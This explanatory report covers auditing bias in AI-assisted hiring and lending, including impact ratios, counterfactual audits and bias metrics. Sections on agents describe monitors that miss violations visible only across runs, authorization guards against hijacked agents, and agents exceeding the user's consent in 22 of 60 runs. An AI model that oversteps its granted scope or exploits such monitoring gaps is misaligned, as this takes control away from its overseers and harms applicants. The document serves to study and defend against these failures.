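An applicant usually must pass several stages, and small disparities can accumulate. If women pass each of three stages at 0.9 times the men's rate, every stage clears the 0.8 threshold, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Disparities at different stages can also favor different groups and cancel out in the final figures.

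In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process at Barcelona Activa, a city employment agency that finds candidates for employers through a vendor's platform, TalentClue. She had about 497,000 records of candidates considered for vacancies between 2017 and 2022. She compared the agency's candidates with the city's labour force to find groups that were missing from the start, then calculated impact ratios as candidates moved through the process. She repeated the calculations by sector, salary, working hours and age, and for combinations such as older women. Hiring of men and women looked balanced overall, but some stages did not.

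Galdón-Clavell also listed what the agency couldn't check at each stage:

| Stage | What the agency lacked |
|---|---|
| Employer submits a vacancy | A procedure for spotting discriminatory requirements |
| Agency assigns an analyst | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| Analyst chooses search terms | A record of the terms |
| Platform searches for candidates | The ranking method, and a record of filters used, which could include age and sex |
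| Platform returns profiles | A record of the people it left out |
| Analyst makes a shortlist | Reasons for including or excluding people |
| Employer interviews and hires | Consistent information about the outcome |

Galdón-Clavell calculated who reached the shortlist despite the vendor's secrecy. But the secrecy kept her from determining whether the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates had caused a disparity, and the agency would need to know the cause to correct the disparity.

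### Auditing a single decision

A poor impact ratio does not tell an employer which rejected applicants to reconsider. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, offers a method for finding them, called the AI Bias Firewall (AIBF):

1. Separate the applicant's qualifications from protected traits, such as sex and race, and from details that stand in for them.
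2. Obtain the applicant's usual score, *s*(*x*).
3. Give the applicant the favoured group's traits, leave the qualifications unchanged, and obtain a new score, *s*(*x*′).
4. Calculate the shift, Δ = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′), and flag the decision if only one of the two scores reaches the pass mark.

One rejected applicant in the test data scored 28.1. With the favoured traits, she would have scored 66.3, enough to pass. The tool's explanation attributes the difference to her sex, age and race, but it accounts for only about 21.5 of the 38 points. This is probably because the explanation comes from a simpler model that approximates the real scores.

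Barach tested the method on models he had trained himself, using two public datasets. In *Adult*, which contains census records, an income above $50,000 stood in for passing a job screen. *COMPAS* contains criminal-justice records, and a low-risk assessment counted as the favourable outcome. On *Adult*, protected traits changed 8.0% of decisions, and 0.90% were rejections of people who would otherwise have passed.

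Barach then ranked all the decisions by the size of the shift. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the wrongly rejected people, while spending the same effort on members of disadvantaged groups found 6%. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the size of the shift scored 0.963 at identifying decisions that the traits had changed, compared with 0.883 for closeness to the pass mark and 0.672 for group membership.

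These results are less informative than they look because the flag in step 4 catches, by definition, every decision Barach counts as biased. Barach counts a decision as biased if it changes between the two scorings, and the shift is the difference between those same two scores. An employer that ran the test would already have a list of all the rejections that changed, which are less than 1% of its decisions, and could review them all. The experiment doesn't test whether the method finds discrimination that someone has established independently.

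Reversing the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio for women on *Adult* from 0.078 to 0.449, and the ratio for non-white people from 0.386 to 0.582. Both ratios remained far below 0.8 because qualifications such as education and hours worked differed between the groups. Barach recommends sending flagged decisions to a person rather than reversing them automatically.

The method suits a program that scores separate fields on a form. A prose résumé is harder to neutralise, because the auditor has to rewrite it without changing anything else, as Rickman had to with the care records. If a care manager allocates help after reading a summary, there is no score to recalculate. An auditor could produce a second summary, but the manager can't judge the case as though she had never seen it.

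### The records an audit needs

An auditor needs a record of who passed and who didn't at each stage. To determine whether a model contributed, the auditor also needs the summary or ranking that the decision-maker saw. Employers and lenders are better placed than providers to keep these records, but must start before the audit, since nobody can reliably reconstruct an unrecorded shortlist years later.

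The auditor also has to know which groups people belong to. Gender was missing from 24% of the Barcelona records, and about 60% of pymetrics's applicants had no recorded race. Gaps like these can change the result. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass, the ratio is 0.84. But if another 30 women left the gender question blank and 5 of them passed, the true ratio is 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed 116 audits published under New York's law and found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data.

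The records also have to include the people the software excluded. Suppose a platform shows an analyst 500 men and 200 women, and she shortlists 100 of the men and 40 of the women. She has shortlisted 20% of each group, so her stage looks equal. But if 1,000 men and 1,000 women were eligible, the platform and the analyst together selected 10% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.40. Barcelona Activa kept no record of the excluded candidates, so it could not have made this comparison.

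### Objections and the auditors' replies

An audit of past decisions comes too late for the people they harmed. Auditors can reply that they don't have to wait for a yearly report. They can run pair tests before anyone uses a tool, and they can use Barach's method to hold a flagged rejection for review before it becomes final. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring by the deployer alongside independent audits. The gender gap in Barcelona narrowed so much over five years that an audit's result would have depended on its date. But a weekly test at the 5% level would raise two or three false alarms a year even if nothing were wrong. A deployer could investigate after one bad week and act only if the gap persisted.

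Small groups produce unreliable ratios. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women pass, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.83. Significance tests help prevent overreaction to such figures but can miss serious harm. With 30 people in each group and about half of them passing, the gap has to reach roughly 25 percentage points to be statistically significant (*z* = 1.96). *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* leaves out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race, and Galdón-Clavell treats a result based on 285 non-binary candidates as only indicative. An employer can get more data by combining several years of decisions for the same job, but the tool or the recruiters may have changed in that time. Small sample size is the hardest objection for auditors to answer, because small minorities and small employers may never produce enough decisions for a firm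 result.

A disparity can also have a fair explanation, such as a difference in relevant experience. Auditors can compare people with similar qualifications if they have the data. Galdón-Clavell lacked that data, and she presents her results as signs of possible unfairness rather than proof of its cause. The choice of comparison also matters, because if a platform steers women towards low-paid vacancies, comparing men and women within each salary band will hide the steering. Pair tests give stronger evidence that a trait changed a decision, but they can't establish whether the employer's job requirements were fair.

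Equal selection rates can hide bad decisions too. Suppose an employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants, with 50 qualified people in each group, and selects 40 from each. If all 40 men but only 20 of the women are qualified, the impact ratio is 1, but a qualified man had an 80% chance of selection and a qualified woman 40%. Yashwant and colleagues include a measure called *equal opportunity*, which would reveal this gap because it compares the selection rates of qualified people only. It requires a trustworthy judgement of who was qualified, and biased past hiring decisions are a poor source for that. Auditors can also examine the reasons for a refusal. In Agarwal and colleagues' mortgage test, a model with nearly equal denial rates still gave more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood versions.

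Finally, a company could choose the jobs, dates or groupings that make its figures look best. Gerchick and colleagues describe concern about such "discrimination-hacking". Auditors can make this harder by choosing the main test before they see the data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and by publishing the number of applicants and successes for every job. Anyone could then recalculate the ratios and see whether an acceptable average came from combining one job that favoured a group with another that disfavoured it.

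## What a check can know and stop at each point in the pipeline

An auditor can compare hundreds of decisions after people have made them, but a filter has to classify each text as it arrives. A more accurate filter would still lack any facts that the text leaves out.

### Identical texts with different uses

A filter that receives only the prompt *p* and the output *x* computes a verdict *f*(*p*, *x*), so it must return the same verdict for two customers who send the same prompt and get the same output. If the output ranks job applicants, the verdict is the same even if one customer's recruiter will read the ranking and the other customer's software will reject everyone below tenth place.

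Suppose a provider receives 1,000 identical requests to rank job applicants. In 950 cases a recruiter makes the choice, which the provider allows. In the other 50, software automatically rejects the low-ranked applicants, which the provider forbids. A filter that blocks the request stops 950 acceptable uses to prevent 50 forbidden ones, and a filter that allows it misses all 50. Blocking one request in ten at random would stop about 95 acceptable uses and 5 forbidden ones, which is the same ratio.

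Suppose that 20 of the 50 offending deployers state truthfully what they will do with the ranking. A context-aware filter can block those 20 without blocking any of the 950 honest customers. The other 30 claim that a recruiter will decide, so the filter can't distinguish them from the honest customers. Blocking everyone who remained would stop about 32 acceptable uses for each forbidden one, which is worse than the 19 for each when all 50 offenders were included.

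Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, describes the same problem in biology, where a question about viruses may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. He argues that users can easily invent context in a conversation, and proposes that providers verify it through identity checks that cost under $2 per user or professional certificates. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) adds that such proof should come from an independent issuer, expire after a set time, and be revocable and auditable.

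Verifying customers' identities would help less in hiring. All 1,000 customers may be genuine employers with genuine recruiters, and confirming this doesn't show what an employer's software does with a ranking.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* points out that a filter's lack of information about the requester's role doesn't imply any particular error rate. Real requests are seldom identical, and a prompt that asks for a one-word answer for each of 400 résumés gives some clue to how the answers will be used. The calculation applies only to the extent that acceptable and forbidden uses produce the same texts.

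### Why one case is not enough

A check with complete information about how a deployer uses a text would still miss some harm. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on checks that can use all the information about one case but never compare cases.

One example is a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In two runs, the user is free at the same hours, but the busy hour is an ordinary meeting in one and a confidential interview in the other, and the assistant offers a different slot in each. Each offer is harmless by itself, but the difference between them shows that the assistant's choice depends on a fact it had no permission to use.

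The rule it breaks is that two runs must lead to the same disclosure if they agree on everything the assistant may take into account. The proof takes three steps:

1. A single run always agrees with itself, so no run breaks the rule alone.
2. An alarm raised about a single run is therefore a false alarm.
3. A monitor that never raises false alarms must stay silent about every run, and so it detects none of the violations.

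The proof applies to any monitor, however capable. In an experiment, nine language models approved almost all the steps of such runs when they saw them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six guardrail systems that Pandey and colleagues surveyed makes this comparison. If an agent's answers also vary at random, the monitor needs a statistical test over many runs.

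Fair lending has a rule of the same form. Two applicants who are alike in everything the lender may consider should get the same decision. A check that examines one file at a time must either raise some false alarms or miss every violation of this rule. It can still enforce a standard that doesn't depend on comparing applicants. If a bank promises a loan to everyone who meets four written conditions, one file is enough to show that a refusal was wrong.

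### A loan summary from model to outcome

In an invented case, a loan officer asks a model for a 150-word summary of a 30-page application. The applicant missed three payments in 2024, and a hospital letter on page 22 explains why. The summary mentions the missed payments but leaves out the letter, and the officer refuses the loan. The table shows what a check at each point could have done.

| Point | What a check can see | What it can stop | When | Main cost | Who controls it |
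|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Test cases, but not the bank's files | A general tendency to omit explanations | Before release | Training, testing and side effects | Provider |
| Provider's service | The prompt, the file and the summary | This summary, or the bank's access | Almost at once for a filter, later for an investigation | Wrongly blocked work, and less privacy | Provider |
| Bank's application | The file, the bank's policy and where the summary goes | An incomplete summary, before the officer reads it | Almost at once | Writing and maintaining the rules | Bank or vendor |
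| Loan officer | The summary, and the file if she opens it | This refusal | Minutes or hours | Staff time | Bank |
| Decision | All applicants and results, if the bank records them | A refusal on hold, or a pattern of refusals | Before the letter goes out, or months later in an audit | Record-keeping, and data on applicants' groups | Bank, sometimes with an outside auditor |
| Outcome | The refusal and the applicant's own circumstances | Nothing in advance, though a complaint may reverse it | Weeks or months later | The applicant's time, and perhaps the home she wanted | Applicant complains; bank, regulator or court decides |

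The provider's service has the text needed to detect the omission, since the letter is in the input and missing from the output. But only a check that compared the two and had a rule about explanations would detect it.

The bank's own application is the earliest point where a check can have access to the file, the bank's policy and the intended use. As with the employer's résumé assistant, a rule there could catch the omission before anyone read the summary, but only if someone had thought to write that rule.

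Checks near the model can catch a problem before anyone is hurt, but the people running them know little about the consequences. More information is available near the outcome, though by then the harm may already have happened. The applicant would recognise at once that the letter mattered, but she may never see the summary. The burden also shifts along the pipeline, from the provider, which pays for testing, to the bank, which pays for review, and then to the applicant, who is harmed by the mistake if neither does enough.

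Someone who wanted to find out why she was refused would need records from several places, because no single record would explain the refusal. Chaturvedi and colleagues list the records each participant can produce: evaluation reports from the provider, logs from the application developer, a record of the review from the professional, and possibly a complaint from the person affected. The logs could show that the model omitted the letter, the review record might show whether the officer opened the file, and the provider's reports might show whether such omissions are common.

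### Fair parts and an unfair whole

A bank could test each step of its loan process for equal treatment and still treat people unequally. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans and must pass two checks, one on income and one on payment history. Each check passes 80 men and 80 women, an impact ratio of 1. The same 20 men fail both checks, so 80 men get loans. But a different 20 women fail each check, so only 60 women get loans. The impact ratio for the whole process is 0.75.

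In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) set out the theory behind such cases. They point out that people who want a home loan or a job usually need only one "yes", so what matters is the chance of at least one acceptance. In their example, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance each time they apply. In the other group, half the people have a 50% chance and half are certain to succeed, so the average is also 75%. After two applications, the chance of at least one acceptance is

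1 − 0.25² = 93.75%

in the uniform group. In the mixed group it is

½ × (1 − 0.5²) + ½ × 1 = 87.5%.

Both decisions treated the groups equally on average, but their combined result doesn't. Dwork and Ilvento don't regard this as a clear injustice, because the weaker applicants' chances rose from 50% to 75%, closer to everyone else's. The example mainly shows that combining decisions can change whether they satisfy a measure of group equality.

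In their more troubling advertising example, a company advertises jobs equally to qualified men and women, but a seller of household goods outbids it for space shown to women, so fewer women see the job ad. The employer could bid more for all women until equal shares of men and women see it. But if the seller bids most for new mothers, the extra job ads go to other women, and a test that compares only men and women would pass even though new mothers still miss out.

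The order in which an employer considers candidates can also affect fairness. If an employer interviews people as they apply and stops when it has filled its vacancies, people with friends at the company may hear of the jobs first and fill them. Dwork and Ilvento prove that an employer with the full list of candidates can avoid this by shuffling the list before applying a fair test. They also show that parts that look unfair can combine into a fair system, so testing one part alone is a poor basis for approving or condemning the whole system.

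### When an agent carries out the decision

An employer can connect a model to its email system and let it send rejections itself. No recruiter then reviews a rejection before it goes out, so the last chance to prevent a wrongful one comes when the model calls the email system to send the message. At that point another program can check whether the model has permission to send it.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that this check must be independent of the model. Training can only make an agent attempt forbidden actions less often. For example, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) proposes penalising a model in training for using more authority than its task needs. Something else still has to refuse the attempts that remain. Surapani and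 colleagues also describe a trade-off in where to put the check. A guard next to the model has the most information about the task, but the agent may be able to reach its tools by another route. The email system can refuse any message, but the only information it has may be that the request came from a valid account.

An agent's permissions are usually much broader than its task. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob. The bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers, so permission covers any amount to anyone. A $500 spending limit would help, but the agent could still send $499. In the paper's system, the bank works out from the user's request which payment to expect and asks the user about anything else. In the paper's test, this system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 improper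 calls.

The idea of fitting permission to a purpose appeared in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), which argues that fixed rules allow too much in some situations and too little in others. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, developed it further in *Sapien*. Sending money is correct when the user has asked for a refund to a customer, but it is theft when the user has asked for a summary of an inbox. Their system works in two steps:

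1. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into a policy. It reads only the request and the descriptions of the available tools, so a malicious email can't influence it. For a refund, the policy might require the agent to look up recent payments first, and then let it send money only to someone who paid, in the amount they paid.
2. As the agent works, a separate program compares each action with the policy and with what the agent has already done, and refuses anything that doesn't fit.

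Agents under these policies completed nearly as many tasks as agents without them. Even if an attacker had taken full control of the agent, the policies would have blocked 93% to 95% of the attacks in one set of test tasks and 62% to 85% in another set with longer tasks.

Narrow permissions can also block access that a task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much access, weighted by risk, different limits remove from an agent that would otherwise have every permission. Limits based on an employee's role removed 27.9%, and adding limits based on the task raised this to 84.4%. But those figures include access removed by mistake, and with both limits in place, 21% of the tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Users who tire of such refusals may be tempted to click "always allow". *Options, Not Clicks*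 (2026) replayed 50 sessions in which agents went beyond the agreed scope 291 times. The "always allow" setting caught none of these violations, while a system that stored the scope of the user's consent caught 278.

An employer could apply the same idea by letting an agent read the applications for one vacancy and send invitations, but holding each rejection until a recruiter approves it. Surapani and colleagues recommend grading checks this way, with little friction for low-risk reading and fresh human approval for external messages, payments and deletions. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) adds that human approval counts only if a qualified reviewer is available before the deadline. Otherwise, the action has to wait or stop. An agent with 388 rejections to send and one busy recruiter to approve them should therefore send none by default.

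These systems mostly check that an agent follows its instructions, so they protect applicants better from an agent that departs from its task than from a careless employer. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien doesn't judge whether the user's request is harmful. If the employer tells the agent to reject everyone below twelfth place, all 388 emails match the task. The emails could also pass the four questions that *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) would ask at every step: who gave the command, whether the overall task has approval, whether the action serves that task, and whether information stays within its proper limits.

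Steps that are each permitted can also add up to something nobody permitted. An agent allowed to read both interview schedules and leave records could infer that a candidate for promotion is pregnant, although neither source records this. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits such combined use based on the original task. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) raises the same concern about permissions spread across several agents in one organisation. Some of these combinations can be detected within a single run. In a test by Pandey and colleagues, an agent's permitted steps together exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs, and a guard that tracked the steps together eliminated the problem.

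### One strong check or several weaker ones

Every point has gaps, and an organisation could put most of its effort into one very good check or spread it over several ordinary ones. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this choice depends on whether the checks fail in the same cases. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if their failures are independent. If all ten fail in exactly the same cases, the risk is still 10%, ten times that of the single safeguard.

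Supporters of several checks assume that the checks' failures are at least partly independent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that each layer deals with a different kind of failure and none can replace another. Supporters of one strong check have to assume that somebody can build it and put it where the harm is visible. If so, it is clear who is responsible, and there are fewer false alarms. If five independent checks each wrongly stop 2% of acceptable cases, together they stop 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. The independence that lets several checks catch more harmful cases therefore also makes them stop more acceptable ones, which somebody then has to rescue.

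*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks fail together, using 560 dangerous actions that an agent might propose. A set of written rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent. Two language models that each missed 10.5% had 5.2% in common, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent.

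Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks,

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the share of cases that all the checks miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two language models, *n* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second model added about a third of an independent check. For the rules and the model together, *n* is about 2.1.

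A check's accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. Yang gave the rules extra patterns that cut their misses by about a fifth, but the models would already have stopped every additional action the rules caught. Nobody tried to evade the checks in this study, and mixing rules with models helped less on an outside set of cases, where the rules missed about half. The results still suggest that an employer gains less than it might expect from having a second language model review the first one's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports strongly correlated errors and warns that applicants could be systematically screened out as a result. Models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, according to research cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

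Checks for harms that depend on use can also fail together because they all lack the same information. A content classifier and two guard models may have very different designs, but if each reads one loan summary at a time, all three will miss a difference between groups. Each check's miss rate for that harm is close to 100%, so multiplying the three rates still gives a combined miss rate close to 100%.

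Zabolotnii found a similar problem when testing his system for deciding whether a coding agent may change a file. The system allowed a change only if every check passed. When a model from another company wrote new test cases, the system let through 35 of the 79 changes it should have stopped, because none of its checks covered those hazards. A bank that already filters its summaries would probably gain more from even a rough comparison of refusals by group than from another filter.

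## Whether tests of a model's outputs predict unequal decisions

A bank can compare its refusals by group only after it has refused people. When choosing a model, it has to rely on tests of the model's outputs, such as scores, summaries and recommendations. If those tests find no difference between groups, the bank may conclude that its lending will be fair too.

Research found little evidence that early bias tests predict how biased a model will be in realistic use. Many of these tests used artificial sentences, for example to check whether a model was more likely to continue "accountant is" with a male or a female word. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared such tests with three realistic tasks, which were writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The tests and tasks all measured how seven models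 associate gender with occupations. The model that looked least biased on the artificial tests was the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than expected by chance. Results on the three realistic tasks also had little relation to one another, so Lum and colleagues recommended a separate test for each use.

None of those tasks involved a decision about a person. In later studies, researchers ask models to score applicants, rank them or approve their loans, which is much closer to what employers and lenders do. But the results still depend on which output the researchers examine and how they measure it.

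### Average scores and the people selected

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether common measures of bias predict who gets selected. They gave ten language models from 2023 and 2024 a job description and a résumé written by GPT-3.5, asked whether the candidate was a good fit, and used the probability of a "yes" as the candidate's score. The résumés covered four jobs. Each pool contained eight candidates, one from each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and the candidates with the highest scores were selected. In a second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by students from ten places in Asia, and the essays with the highest grades were selected.

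For each group, the researchers calculated the *selection gap*, the difference between its selection rate and that of a reference group (White men for the résumés, native speakers for the essays). They then checked how closely each measure of bias followed the selection gap. A common measure is the average score gap,

*d* = average score of group A − average score of group B.

As an alternative, they proposed the *rank-biserial correlation*, which uses only the order of the scores. To calculate it, an auditor pairs every candidate in group A with every candidate in group B:

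*r* = *f* − *u*,

where *f* is the share of pairs in which A's candidate scores higher and *u* is the share in which B's candidate does. If A's candidates win 12 of 16 pairs and lose 4, *r* is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the two groups win equally often.

The table shows how well each measure predicted the selection gap. A value of 1 means the measure and the gap rose and fell exactly together, and 0 means they were unrelated. The "qualified only" columns compare the selection rates of qualified candidates.

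| Measure | Résumés, everyone | Résumés, qualified only | Essays, everyone | Essays, qualified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The average score gap worked fairly well for essays but was almost useless for résumés. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that this is because the essay grades were fairly evenly spread, while most résumé scores were high and a few were extremely low. A very low score reduces a group's average without affecting who comes first. Suppose four candidates in one group score 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.41, and four in another score 0.95, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.93. The first group's average is 0.83 and the second's is 0.94, which suggests a bias against the first group. But if there are two places, the first group gets both. The rank-biserial correlation correctly shows this advantage,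 with a value of 0.5 in the first group's favor.

In the résumé task, the common measures often rated models with larger selection gaps as fairer, so an employer who uses a fairness score to choose between products could pick the one with the larger gap. The measures also underestimated how much White women were disadvantaged.

The selections in this experiment came directly from the scores, with no recruiter to depart from the ranking, so a measure based on rank order will naturally predict them well. The more informative result is that the average score gap, calculated from the same scores, predicted almost nothing.

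### Why the number of places matters

Even the rank-biserial correlation can miss a large gap. Suppose the candidates in group A score 9, 8, 2 and 1, and those in group B score 6, 5, 5 and 4. Both groups average 5. The candidates with 9 and 8 beat everyone in group B, and those with 2 and 1 lose to everyone, so A wins 8 of the 16 pairs and loses 8. The average score gap and the rank-biserial correlation are both zero, but the selections are seldom equal:

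| Places | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |

If the employer has two places, both go to group A. If it has six, everyone in group B gets a place but only half of group A does. The scores are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which group will lose without also knowing how many people the employer will select.

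*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) assumes that a selector's estimates of people's quality are right on average for every group but vary more for one group than for another. It proves that if the selector ignores group membership, the group with less varied estimates is under-represented when fewer than half of the candidates are picked, and the other group is under-represented when more than half are. Most employers interview far fewer than half of their applicants, so a model whose scores vary less for one group could harm that group even if the group's average score is no lower.

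Cyberey and colleagues also varied the number of places, from one to five in each pool of eight. For résumés, the average score gap remained a poor predictor, with a correlation between 0.13 and 0.19. Even their most selective case had one place for every eight candidates, whereas an employer that interviews 12 of 400 applicants chooses one in 33. Because that employer knows the number of places, it can have the model rank a test set of applications, take the top 3%, and compare the selection rates directly, without needing either measure.

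### Summaries and rankings of the same résumés

A hiring tool often produces more than one kind of output, and a finding of no bias in one may not hold for the others. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two stages of hiring, which they chose after interviewing companies that use language models in hiring. In the first stage, an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers, ranks résumés by their similarity to a job posting. In the second, a language model summarises the top-ranked résumés for a recruiter. The researchers gave each résumé names typical of Black or White men or women and left the rest unchanged.

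Seshadri and colleagues compared the summaries on reading ease, length, sentiment, subjectivity and how favourably they portrayed the person. Up to about 20% of the statistical tests found a difference between summaries for names of different races, and no more than 3% found one for names of different genders. The first figure is a share of tests, though at one point the researchers describe it as the share of candidates who would get a less favourable summary. A test over many summaries can detect a difference too small for a reader to notice. The measures cover style and tone, so they could also miss important differences in content. For example, a summary that left out a woman's management experience could pass if it was as long and as positive as the man's.

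Six human resources professionals helped check the measures by choosing between pairs of summaries that were deliberately made to differ, for example in whether they gave figures for a candidate's achievements. Most had some preference, and the measures detected the differences. That makes the measures more credible, but nobody tested whether the smaller differences between Black and White candidates' summaries would change a recruiter's choice.

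The ranking stage was much less stable. When the researchers changed the gender or race that a name suggested, a résumé in the top five dropped out of the top five 46% of the time on average. An employer that tested only the summaries for gender bias would have seen a nearly perfect result and missed the instability in the rankings.

Much of the instability had nothing to do with race or gender. Swapping a name for another from the same group had about as large an effect as swapping it for one from a different group, and replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of one model's top-five résumés out of the top five. The measure also counts only losses, because it tracks only résumés that start in the top five. A difference between the two directions of a swap is therefore better evidence of bias. With Mistral's embedding model, 63% of top-five résumés dropped out when a male name became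 female, but only 28% did when a female name became male.

The choice of measure could also reverse how a product ranked for fairness. Cohere's embedding model lost the fewest résumés when names were changed, so it looked the fairest of the four models on that test. But its results were the most unequal on average when the researchers pooled all versions of the résumés and checked whether the four groups were equally common at the top. White women were the largest group in its top 10% for 48% of the job postings, and Black men were the largest for 4%.

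### Mortgage denials and the reasons for them

A lender might test only a model's loan approvals and denials, because these outputs are closest to the lender's own decisions. The mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues shows what such a test can miss. They gave both applications in each of 8,373 pairs to four small open models under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. When a model denied an application, it also had to select reasons from the nine standard codes that US lenders report, such as insufficient cash or collateral.

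The researchers analysed the results separately for neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations in each of five states. The table gives the number of these 15 combinations in which a model treated the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly worse under the basic instructions. The second column covers only applications that the model denied in both versions.

| Model | Higher denial rate | More reasons for denial |
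|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 12 |

The largest gap in denial rates was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. Llama-3.1-8B denied about 55% of applications there, but 34% when the same applicants appeared to be buying in a mostly White neighbourhood.

Mistral-7B would have passed a test of its decisions almost everywhere, but the reasons it listed for denials differed. In the same New York comparison, it listed an average of 3.47 reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood version and 2.56 for the other version. "Other" appeared in 51.3% of the first group of denials and 7.7% of the second. The reasons matter to applicants even if the decision would have been the same, because someone who learns that they have too little cash can save more or dispute the figure, while "Other"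 doesn't identify anything to correct.

Some of the stated reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, which its developers adapted for financial work, cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in 7 of the 15 combinations, although the applications contained no credit information. Three of the models cited collateral more often for these neighbourhoods, although the ratio of the loan to the property's value was the same in both versions.

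The researchers then tried three anti-bias instructions. One told the model to be fair and obey the law on equal credit, another told it to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, and the last gave it the role of a fair-lending examiner. The effects differed by model:

- The instruction to ignore demographics cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap in denials from 12.0 points to 5.6, but barely changed the finance model's gap and slightly increased Qwen's.
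- The examiner role increased the gap for both Llama models, to 14.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.8 to 9.7 for the finance model.
- The general instruction to be fair increased Qwen's gap from 4.1 points to 6.8.

The instructions also changed the reasons Llama-3.1-8B gave. Under the basic prompt, it did not cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, but when told to ignore demographics, it did so in 10 of the 15 combinations. A lender that looked only at denials would have seen the gap fall by half and adopted the prompt, unaware that the model had begun to attribute credit problems to these applicants without evidence.

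Qwen's reasons became vaguer under the general instruction. In all 15 combinations, it cited "Other" more often when denying minority-neighbourhood applications than when denying the others. It also gave fewer reasons for denying minority-neighbourhood applications, which could look like an improvement. Across the four models, the number of combinations with the disparity in "Other" rose from 20 to 35 out of 60.

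These figures may overstate what would happen at a bank. The applications lacked credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information and may have given the neighbourhood more weight than they would with a complete application. The prompt also stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out. The researchers used one chat format for all the models rather than each model's own, which may have weakened the anti-bias instructions. Lenders are also more likely to use larger models. But the comparison between decisions and reasons holds within each model, so these weaknesses don't explain why Mistral-7B looked fair by one measure and unfair by the other.

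### Three outputs about the same candidate

In hiring, a single model may estimate a candidate's salary, suggest suitable jobs and write a recommendation. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested all three tasks on the same candidates. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, so that a man and a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups appeared to have the same qualifications and career. Only the name, title, pronouns, a sentence about memberships and some descriptive words differed. For example, a man might be described as "decisive" and a woman as "empathetic". Five models read every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness.

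| Output | Difference between male and female versions |
|---|---|
| Salary estimate | Higher for men with every model in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82% |
| First job suggested | A managerial job 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men |
| Written recommendation | More words about warmth for women, more about assertiveness for men |

The models' salary estimates consistently favoured men. In the role of recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries that averaged $899 a year higher for the male version of a résumé. An auditor who looked only at job titles would report a small difference, and one who read only the recommendations might think that the models favoured women, because women's recommendations were warmer and very slightly more positive in tone.

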